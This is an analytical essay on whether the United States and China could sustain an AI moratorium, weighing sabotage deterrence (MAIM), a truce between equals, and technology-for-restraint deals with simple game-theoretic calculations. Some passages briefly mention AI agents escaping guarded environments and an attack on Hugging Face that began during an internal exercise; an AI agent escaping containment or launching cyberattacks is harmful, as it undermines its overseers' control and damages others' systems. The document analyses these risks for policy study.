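Sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are easy targets because the data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. To make the standoff safer, it proposes that governments discuss what would provoke an attack, let each other see more of their AI projects, and avoid protecting those projects so heavily that only a drastic attack could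 stop them. The article is a reply to critics, published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

prize = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

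Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the loss from attacking whatever the outcome. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If π is 90%, a prize worth about 12 would justify the strike. If π is 10%, the prize would have to be worth 910. Submarines and other weapons that survive a first strike therefore deter one by lowering π. In the same model, a country cannot strike back after losing the race to a controlled superintelligence, so it has to act before the race ends.

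Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war because neither could win by striking first, whereas MAIM calls for striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from Cold War deterrence and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But unlike Iran, the United States and China could both answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

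### What would trigger an attack, and who would notice?

Hendrycks's main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion," in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. A nuclear attack is a much clearer trigger, as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, because nobody could mistake such an attack for ordinary business.

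*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why AI research is hard to police. A country could hand over a little more of the work to AI each month and never take a step big enough to justify an attack. A model built to write software might also turn out to be good at AI research. Once a rival saw that research was fully automated, it could have very little time to respond.

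Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. Governments could also clarify their limits through talks or, if those failed, through small acts of sabotage as warnings. But the power grid comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country can easily avoid attacking a power grid, while one that wants better AI for its economy would keep moving towards the unclear limit as it improved its AI.

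Each government would also have to know how far the other had come. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways to get this wrong. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that made them far more useful. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had achieved so much with relatively little hardware. Arnold adds that a spy who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how to copy its work, so monitoring could speed up the race.

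More openness would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, so it would need the inspections first. The state could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be the kind of blackmail states usually resist.

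Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They are right that MAIM is not the only source of danger, but a false alarm is more dangerous when a government has announced that it will attack on suspicion.

### Could sabotage stop a determined rival?

Cyberattacks would probably delay training. Developers track performance closely, so they might notice interference early and return to a saved version of the model. Attacks on hardware would have to reach many different machines before their owners could switch them off. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he had seen, sabotage slowed both countries but didn't stop either of them.

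Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that missiles would work better. They argue neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to deterrence, because it would slow both countries instead of speeding them up. But they warn that better security could rule out covert sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving only threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

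A delay might not deter anyone. RAND's critics point out that a country whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would have lost by stopping voluntarily, so it might as well try. The prisoner's dilemma used earlier shows how much this matters. Mutual restraint was worth 3 to each country, and racing while the other held back was worth 4. Now suppose the country that holds back also tries to sabotage the racer:

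| Value of a failed bid to the country that raced | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| **3, the same as restraint** | 100% |
| **2, because it wasted money and lost equipment** | More than 50% |
| **1, because it also suffered wider punishment** | More than 33% |

Attacking targets beyond a rival's AI project makes deterrence easier but increases the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that their plan would be useful even against a country set on racing, because that country would have to spend money on defenses and might choose less risky research methods. This is a reasonable argument that the plan would slow a rival, though that is a smaller benefit than stopping one.

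In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates the chance that sabotage or the threat of it would matter. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it would respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by six months. He then gives a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold.

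The first probability may be too high for now. Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching. If the first probability were 30%, the total would fall to about 11%. Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow, which would raise both numbers again.

### A threat or a training limit?

MAIM's main trigger concerns how AI research is done, so a company could do a very large training run without setting it off as long as people remained in charge. Hendrycks and Khoja hope their plan would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years while governments developed something more stable, and they do not claim it has to prevent superintelligence to be useful. They describe threats, openness and inspections as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, and say that a wary government would not accept a voluntary halt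 unless it could detect and stop a violation.

Abecassis would move the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Rivals can see a data center long before they can tell whether an AI is doing research by itself. This version would come close to a training cap, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it. It would also delay many benefits of advanced AI, so a government would have to fear its rival much more to accept it. Abecassis asked in 2025 why neither country was already threatening sabotage to stop the other's AI. The texts the two governments published in September 2026 contain no such threat.

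Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its data centers, keep pace with China, and prepare society for attacks and accidents involving AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to discourage conflict by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt. These measures could make war less likely, but hiding and dispersing data centers would make it harder for inspectors to verify a later limit on training.

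Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and at different times in different fields, so that no single step would give one country total power. If leaders shared that view, they would have less reason to attack and less reason to demand a halt.

A leader could also try to make its victory less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers ways the United States could do this, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI models and using hardware to prevent those models from having certain capabilities. Delaney doubts that a promise made before the United States gained a decisive advantage could bind it afterwards, when other countries could no longer enforce it.

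### A truce between equals

DeepSeek's R1 led many Americans to call for a faster race. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) drew the opposite conclusion. It compares the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably race an opponent who has ten miles to go, but two runners at the same starting line should agree to cancel the race.

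Suppose winning the race is worth 10, losing is worth −20 and a truce is worth 0. A leading country with a 90% chance of winning can expect 7 from racing, so it would refuse a truce. Two equal rivals, each with a 50% chance, can expect −5, so both would prefer a truce. Racing is worth more than a truce only if a country's chance of winning is above two-thirds.

This explains why both might sign, but not why either would comply. If one country could raise its chance of winning to 80% by racing in secret during the truce, its expected payoff would be 4, compared with 0 for keeping the truce. Both sides would then face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side would notice early enough to hold the cheater's chance of winning to 60%, the expected payoff from cheating would be −2 and the truce could last. The problem is worst between close rivals. In Gan's model, equal rivals have the least time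 to respond to a breakout, and Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader cuts more corners when it can see a close follower.

Goldstein and Salib also consider a race in which each extra bit of lead is worth more than the last. For example, a 5% lead might bring a 5% gain, and a 10% lead a 20% gain. They argue that equal rivals have little reason to invest in such a race, since the first steps ahead earn the least and the other side can match them. But a government that plans for the long term might take those first steps to reach the more valuable later ones. Their argument is strongest if each side is sure that the other can and will keep up.

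Their solution is a joint American and Chinese laboratory with two chief executives, equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. Both countries would get its models at the same time, so neither would have to fear a sudden defeat. Other laboratories could keep some secrets as long as both governments were confident that the joint one had the best models. The plan would require the United States to share its most valuable technology with its main rival. It would replace the race with shared development rather than a moratorium, because the joint laboratory would keep training more capable systems.

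The truce also depends on the two countries being close in AI capability. Goldstein and Salib were unsure in 2025 whether China had caught up, and in late 2026 released Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly six to eight months. That gap may be small enough for Washington to worry about losing, but Trump speaks as though the United States can expect to win.

### Technology in return for restraint

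A leader that does not want equality could instead offer the follower benefits for staying behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) takes this idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities and helps them use that technology safely.

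In the model, two countries accumulate discoveries in AI. In each period, a country decides whether to spend 1 on research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both countries. Any discovery by the leading country could be "transformative AI," a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period and the loser suffers a loss.

Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently. The follower gets new technology without paying for research, both countries suffer fewer accidents, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first.

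Sharing reduces the leader's income. In Stafford and Trager's main example, each discovery is worth 0.9 a period to a country that has it alone, or 0.45 to each country if both have it. Suppose the leader has 12 discoveries and the follower has 10 of them. The leader earns 6.3 a period and the follower earns 4.5. If the leader makes another discovery and shares an old one, its income rises to 6.75. If it makes the discovery but shares nothing, its income rises to 7.2. The leader gives up the extra 0.45 only because the follower might otherwise race and win.

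The size of the gap decides whether that threat is strong enough:

| Follower is behind by | Follower's choice | Leader's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 discovery** | Race, because it has a good chance of winning | Share | Race |
| **2 discoveries** | Accept the deal | Share | Deal |
| **3 or more discoveries** | Accept the deal | Keep its discoveries, because it will probably win anyway | Race |

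In this example, the winner gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. If the loser lost only 1, the follower would accept a deal whatever the gap between them, but the leader would never offer one because a race would pose too little risk to it. A larger loss can therefore make a deal possible by giving the leader more reason to avoid a race.

The middle gap is not always necessary, because a follower that is far enough behind gives up without being paid if ordinary AI advances are worth little. If those advances are worth too much, no gap prevents a race. We cannot use the example to judge whether the current gap is suitable, because nobody can convert China's lag into a number of discoveries.

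Stafford and Trager find that some deals survive even if the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research. These deals survive when transformative AI is probably far off, or when accidents are likely or severe, because the drawbacks of cheating then outweigh the chance of winning. Deals can also survive if the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries and instead receives technology on a fixed schedule. But a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to share, and the follower then goes back to racing because it cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

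The biggest obstacle to using this model for a moratorium is that only the follower stops, accepting that it will lose, while the leader continues to transformative AI. A Chinese government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage would need an enormous amount in return to agree to that. One that cared mainly about using AI in factories and public services might find the deal more attractive. Stafford and Trager say that a total ban might be better for the most dangerous technologies.

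The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only partial evidence that trade can produce restraint. Washington and Moscow added guarantees of civilian technology after other countries objected to giving up nuclear weapons for nothing. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. But many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons also had a powerful ally to protect them, and China would have no such ally if the United States reached superintelligence first.

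### Paying with chips, model access or tariff relief

The nuclear record also shows that offering technology in exchange for restraint can backfire. According to studies that Stafford and Trager cite, countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them. One of the studies found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons program, so the conditions attached to the help seem to matter.

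Offering chips carries the same danger. Stafford and Trager count relaxed export controls as a form of technology sharing, and more chips would be a valuable incentive for Chinese companies that complain of a shortage. But the same chips could later train a forbidden model, and a follower with more computing power would need less time for a breakout. Washington could reduce the risk by delivering chips only to monitored data centers. It has already weakened this incentive by licensing H200 sales without a promise of restraint from Beijing.

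The United States could instead let Chinese companies use American models over the internet without giving them the weights, and cut off access at once if China broke the deal. Chinese laboratories might still train their own models on the American models' answers, as American companies already accuse them of doing.

Tariff relief would not directly help China train AI, but Stafford and Trager's results for cash payments suggest a different problem. The leader keeps advancing while it pays, and once it is far enough ahead, it no longer needs to buy the follower's restraint. The follower foresees this and races while it still can. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology can avoid the problem because the follower never falls further behind, so it can still return to the race.

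That objection to cash is weaker if both countries stop training, because new training runs would not widen the gap and China could resume training if Washington restored the tariffs. Tariff relief might therefore suit a mutual halt better than the one-sided deal in the model, but it would still give only China a reason to sign. The United States would need some other benefit, such as Chinese trade concessions or protection from being overtaken. A president who expected to win a decisive advantage would be unlikely to give it up for either.

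### What each bargain asks of the two governments

| | Threat of sabotage | Truce between equals | Technology for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they must believe** | A rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival, and the rival's threats are real | Either could lose, and losing would hurt more than winning would help | The leader must fear being overtaken; the follower must prefer steady gains to a chance of victory |
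| **What they must reveal** | Enough to distinguish ordinary AI work from a bid for dominance | Their best models, and proof that they have no better ones | The leader must share real advances; the follower may have to prove it has stopped |
| **Who stops training** | Possibly nobody, unless the trigger is a limit on computation | Nobody, if a joint laboratory continues | The follower only |

A sudden jump in capability could undo any of these arrangements. If two rivals had been equal, the one that pulled ahead would have a new reason to prefer racing. In a technology-sharing deal, a leader that jumped further ahead might stop sharing because the follower could no longer catch up, while a follower that made a secret breakthrough might decide it could win.

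Under MAIM, a rival could miss a jump in AI capability until after it happened, or could attack a harmless project because of a rumor. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. Abecassis thinks it might take only days or weeks. If he is right, waiting for proof could leave a government too late to respond, so it would have to decide whether to attack on ambiguous evidence.

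## Could a moratorium hold if the two sides do not share a fear of losing control?

A moratorium could still hold, but each government would need some other reason to think that racing might end in disaster. If even one government sees no danger, the agreement in Gan's example fails when inspections are as burdensome as Gan assumes. Fear of a great-power war is the best substitute, because it can also be a reason to limit training. Fears of terrorism, hacking accidents or lost political control mostly call for limits on how people use, release or gain access to AI.

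### Who is afraid, and of whose AI?

The two governments' fears can combine in four ways:

| | Beijing fears losing control | Beijing does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington fears losing control** | Both may want a halt, but each has to trust the other to keep it | Washington may slow down alone; Beijing needs another reason to stop |
| **Washington does not** | Beijing wants American limits but has to find something to offer for them | Neither wants a halt unless racing carries some other danger |

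If only Washington is afraid, it might hold back without any agreement. Roussel and colleagues assume both countries see the danger the same way, but their formulas also work when their views differ. Suppose the United States leads by 0.2 on their scale and rates the harm from losing control at 5, while China rates it at 1. The United States then does best by being careful, even while China races. Caution lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because only a Chinese victory would be dangerous.

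In Gan's example, however, a country that waits while its rival races gets 0.6, and 1.0 if it races too. The results differ because Gan gives the waiting country no share of strategic control, while the careful leader in the other model is still more likely than not to win. A frightened Washington might therefore slow down alone while it had a comfortable lead, but would be less likely to in a close race.

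If only Beijing fears losing control, stopping its own laboratories would not protect it, because the most capable systems are American. Beijing would therefore have a strong reason to ask for American limits but a weaker one to accept its own.

In public, Xi Jinping seems more worried than Donald Trump about losing control of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. But Xi's call for human control could refer to faulty AI agents that people can still switch off. Quite possibly, neither leader fears losing control enough to stop training.

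### Gan's agreement with no danger

Gan's game uses the risks that governments perceive, so setting them to zero shows how two governments that perceive no risk would behave. Gan does not consider this case, so the right-hand column below comes from a separate calculation with his formulas.

| | With Gan's risks | With no risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| **A country breaks out successfully** | 3.2 | 4.2 |
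| **Both race** | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| **A country waits while its rival races** | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Gain from a mutual pause over a race** | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| **Chance of timely discovery needed to deter cheating** | 32% | 70% |
| **Response window needed at Gan's price** | 6.9 months | 54 months |

Without a fear of losing control, avoiding a mutual race is worth much less. In Gan's example, 0.9 of the original gain of 1.5 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs. When the risk is zero, only the 0.6 remains.

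Deterrence also becomes harder, because a country has more to gain from breaking out and less to fear. With the initial response window of 12 months, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost each country about 2.7 at Gan's price of 27, more than four times what the agreement is worth to it. The price would have to fall to about 6 for the agreement to begin, and below 3 for it to last two years, because growing computing power shortens the window.

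Even the gain of 0.6 is doubtful. It depends on a pause saving the country money, but companies build frontier AI because they expect to profit from it. If the lost profits were as large as the savings, two governments that did not fear losing control would gain nothing from a pause and would not pay for any inspections.

### When only one side sees the danger

The agreement also fails if the leader perceives Gan's original risks and the follower perceives no risk. Deterring the follower takes as much monitoring as before, and the follower will still pay only 0.6 towards the cost.

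If only the leader fears losing control, it could pay part of the follower's monitoring costs. But together the two countries would pay at most 2.1 for monitoring that costs them 5.4. With this subsidy, the agreement could begin once the price of monitoring fell to about 10.5, rather than 6. The figures are the same if only the follower fears losing control, because both countries start with 12 months to respond.

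Very strong fear on one side creates a different problem. Suppose the leader thinks that a race between both countries carries more than a 56% chance of catastrophe, and that a race by one country carries half that risk. Its threat to resume training if the follower broke the moratorium would then not be credible, which is also true at first under the risks in Gan's simulation. Without a credible threat, no inspections could deter a follower that did not fear losing control.

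If both governments kept Gan's proportions between the three levels of risk, they would have to put the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race at about 28% for the agreement to begin at his price. Not all of that risk has to come from AI escaping control, because the formula defines a catastrophe as anything that destroys what a country values, and racing only has to make it more likely.

### War as a substitute

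Gan's agreement could begin even if AI were perfectly obedient, provided both governments put the chance that a mutual race would cause a war at about 21%. This assumes that the war would destroy everything both countries value, that a race by one country carries half the risk of a mutual race, and that a mutual pause carries none. If a race by one country were as likely to cause war as a mutual race, 15% would be enough, because a country that cheated would face the full risk. A less destructive war would have to be more likely to have the same effect.

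A risk gives a government reason to stop training only to the extent that the AI race increases it. A government might think war over Taiwan quite likely and still have no reason to stop, unless it thought the race made that war more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that it does, because Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

They describe other ways a race could lead to war, and these call for different remedies:

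- Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and weaker nuclear powers might let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" launch system is a precedent. Limits on military use deal with this danger directly.
- Each government could overestimate its own strength. More openness about AI systems would help, even if training continued.
- A government could attack because it expected its rival's AI to become decisive. This is the best case for a training limit, since a promise about how to use the system would not remove the new power behind it.

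But leaders who are sceptical of superintelligence may not fear a shift in power. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it. They also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, although the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

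A government that expects AI to be decisive has more to lose from a war, but it also has more to gain from strategic control. If the value of strategic control doubles in Gan's example, the minimum chance of war needed for an agreement rises from 21% to about 25%. The increase is modest because a war would also destroy more.

Fear of war could even be an argument against a moratorium. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether the greatest danger lies in the race or in the uncertain years before AGI arrives. If it lies in those years, a long halt would prolong the danger.

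### Misuse, accidents and political control

Even advocates of a halt have reasons for it besides loss of control. Scher and colleagues also list economic disruption, wars set off by new military capabilities, and large-scale cyberattacks. But a government with these worries might have easier remedies than a halt:

| Fear | Most direct remedy | When it would justify limiting training |
|---|---|---|
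| **Terrorist misuse** | Limits on release and access | If companies cannot keep their models from being stolen |
| **Accidental cyberattacks** | Secure testing and tighter permissions for AI agents | If containment keeps failing |
| **Loss of political control at home** | Licensing and state oversight | If the rulers do not trust even a state-run project |

Terrorist misuse was the first AI danger on which Washington announced a plan to work with Beijing in 2026. A company can prevent much of this misuse by restricting who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Those restrictions stop working once someone steals the model's weights or the company publishes them. A government with no fear of losing control of AI could therefore accept a rule that no developer may train a model too dangerous to publish until it can protect the model's weights from theft. The rule would limit a developer's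 training only until its security was good enough.

In Gan's example, the risk of an ordinary terrorist attack would also add little to the value of a moratorium. The 21% chance of total war lowers the value of a mutual race by about 0.6. An attack that destroyed 5% of what a country values would lower it by only 0.15, even if the attack were certain. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus could be far worse, so fear of biological weapons is a stronger reason for restraint than fear of hacking.

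The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal exercise, so limits on release are not enough to prevent accidents. Better isolation and closer monitoring would deal with that problem, and a company could add both without training smaller models. A government would have reason to consider a training limit only if more capable agents kept escaping from better-guarded environments.

Political control is the most personal motive for the leaders. But a government that shared Katzke and Futerman's fear of the few people who would control a superintelligence might respond by taking over the project. Xi might prefer a Party-run laboratory to none, and an American president might likewise prefer one run by the Pentagon. A takeover would protect the government from its own companies but make the other government more afraid.

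Several moderate fears could still add up to a reason to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the race to include misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI, and finds that together these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. This finding is better support for agreements that keep dangerous AI from other states and groups than for a moratorium, because two leading powers can stop others from getting a technology while continuing to develop it themselves.

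### Does the fear have to be shared?

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks self-interest will lead both governments to ban uncontrollable AGI once their leaders understand the danger. He argues that neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party wants to lose power to a machine, so each would forbid its own companies to build one, whatever the other did. The two governments would then share an interest in extending the ban to everyone else. The argument is attractive because neither government has to trust the other before it acts at home.

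A moratorium can hold without a shared fear of losing control if leaders become sure enough of disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if a rushed project has a 15% chance of catastrophe, a country facing an equal rival that keeps racing should pause only if the harm from losing control exceeds about 8.9 on the model's scale. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% and racing brings the same increase in speed, the threshold falls to about 0.7. Nearly any government that considered catastrophe clearly worse than defeat would then pause even if its rival did not.

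MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed halt similarly calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Tegmark's argument works only if leaders accept something close to that. If they held only a vaguer belief that AI is dangerous, they would still need an agreement. It is far from clear that more information would make Trump or Xi so pessimistic, since experts who know the evidence well still disagree.

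Abraham and colleagues expect both countries to keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of "a common knowledge of the global risks." In game theory, common knowledge means that both sides know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on, so it is not enough for the two governments to share a worry privately. Suppose each rates the harm from losing control at 2 in Roussel and colleagues' model. Each then has to be 79% confident that its equal rival will pause before it will pause itself. If each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other shares its fear, both will race, even though both would have preferred to pause.

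The RAND researchers make a good case that common knowledge would help, but their model gives both countries the same information and the same view of the risks, so it does not test whether two governments with different fears could reach a deal. Washington and Beijing do not yet have that common knowledge. Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen but did not discuss how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

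Advocates of conditional treaties propose letting governments sign before they agree about the danger, because a government that expects no danger would not expect a pause. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposes adding China to the network of safety institutes that would judge whether a model is safe. It also suggests that shared controls on computing power could replace current American chip restrictions, which would give Beijing a reason to sign even if it did not fear losing control.

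Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* gives a reason to sign such deals early by comparing them to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only if they sign it before lightning strikes. Similarly, two governments that do not know who will win the AI race, or whether anyone will, may accept terms that one of them would refuse later.

Suppose a government would lose 2 units of value by pausing, and it thinks there is a 5% chance that the treaty will require a pause. Its expected loss from signing is only 0.1 units, so a small benefit, such as a better view of its rival's laboratories, could persuade it to sign. But if test results then trigger a pause, it loses the full 2 units. It will keep its promise only if the results frighten it or if it would lose more by breaking the promise. Unlike an insurer, neither Washington nor Beijing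 has to answer to a court. A conditional treaty is therefore easier to sign than to comply with, and it is most likely to hold if the alarming evidence changes the doubtful government's mind.

Sceptics expect little beyond incident channels. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's results might already be near the limit of what the relationship would allow. The Shenzhen summit supports his view. Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If friendly leaders could not get further at their third meeting of the year, a lack of trust between them is probably not the main obstacle.

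A more hopeful view is that small agreements could come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that both sides might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. This could help if both governments already prefer a mutual halt and only distrust stands in the way. It would help less if one government would rather win the AI race, since a more trusting rival would also be easier to cheat.

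### How a government could show that it means it

Both governments have reasons to exaggerate their fear of losing control of AI. China could claim to be afraid to slow down the United States, which is ahead, and the United States could do so to justify chip controls. A government's stated fear is convincing only if the government backs it with sacrifices that it would not make without that fear.

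For example, suppose that delaying a new model loses any government 1 unit of advantage, and that convincing its rival that it fears losing control is worth 0.6 units. If a government expects the delay to prevent 0.7 units of harm from accidents, its net loss is only 0.3, so the delay is worthwhile. A government that sees no danger would lose the full 1 and will not delay. The delay is a credible signal because only a government that fears accidents expects to gain safety from it. It is less reliable if it would also persuade the rival to stop training, because a government planning a breakout might accept a loss of 1 for that.

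By this standard, safety research is a useful but weak signal. Rendall and colleagues say that sharing it would show cooperative intentions, and that bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety would be an important first step. But they point out that no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A government determined to win would therefore have reason to share safety methods too, just as the United States shared nuclear weapon locks during an arms race it had no plans to stop.

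A government would give stronger evidence that it fears losing control if it held back one of its leading models while its rival released a similar one, or let foreign inspectors into its best data centers before the other side did the same. Either step would be hard to explain as an attempt to gain an advantage. The two governments could also start with dangers that worry them both. For example, they could exchange detailed monitoring reports on cyberattacks by AI agents while still disagreeing about superintelligence.

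American actions just before the Shenzhen summit gave a different signal. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding on military AI and said in the same interview that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, Rediff reports. These measures might give the United States more time to be careful, but a country that only wanted to win could adopt the same ones.

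A divided government is also hard to read. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that officials in Beijing attributed the latest curbs to divisions within the Trump administration. If a president sounds conciliatory while his departments tighten restrictions, the rival government has to guess whether the president or the departments will decide if the next training run goes ahead.

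If a government convinced its rival that it considered any race suicidal, the rival would not believe its threat to restart training. The government would do better to show that it was frightened enough to want a halt but still willing to race if the other side broke it.

### Would shared fear be enough?

Two governments that both fear losing control of AI could still race, because mutual racing remains a stable outcome in Gan's game and in much of Roussel and colleagues' model. They might also fear defeat more than catastrophe, and so keep racing even if they believed every warning about AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warns that officials could come to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if they found falling behind unacceptable. The paper compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red," which treated communist rule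 as worse than nuclear war.

Governments that feared the same disaster could still disagree about which systems might cause it. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse," in which the least cautious party decides the outcome because any party can act alone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. A training cap would reduce this problem by taking the decision away from individual developers, but the two governments would still have to agree on when to raise the cap.

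Finally, shared fear may not last long enough to sustain a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues expect that, in a game played over time, a country would keep pausing only until it gained less from further safety work than from getting ahead of its rival. Successful safety research during a halt would bring that point closer. The two governments might also disagree about when they had reached it, and the one that felt safe first would want to resume training while the other was still afraid.
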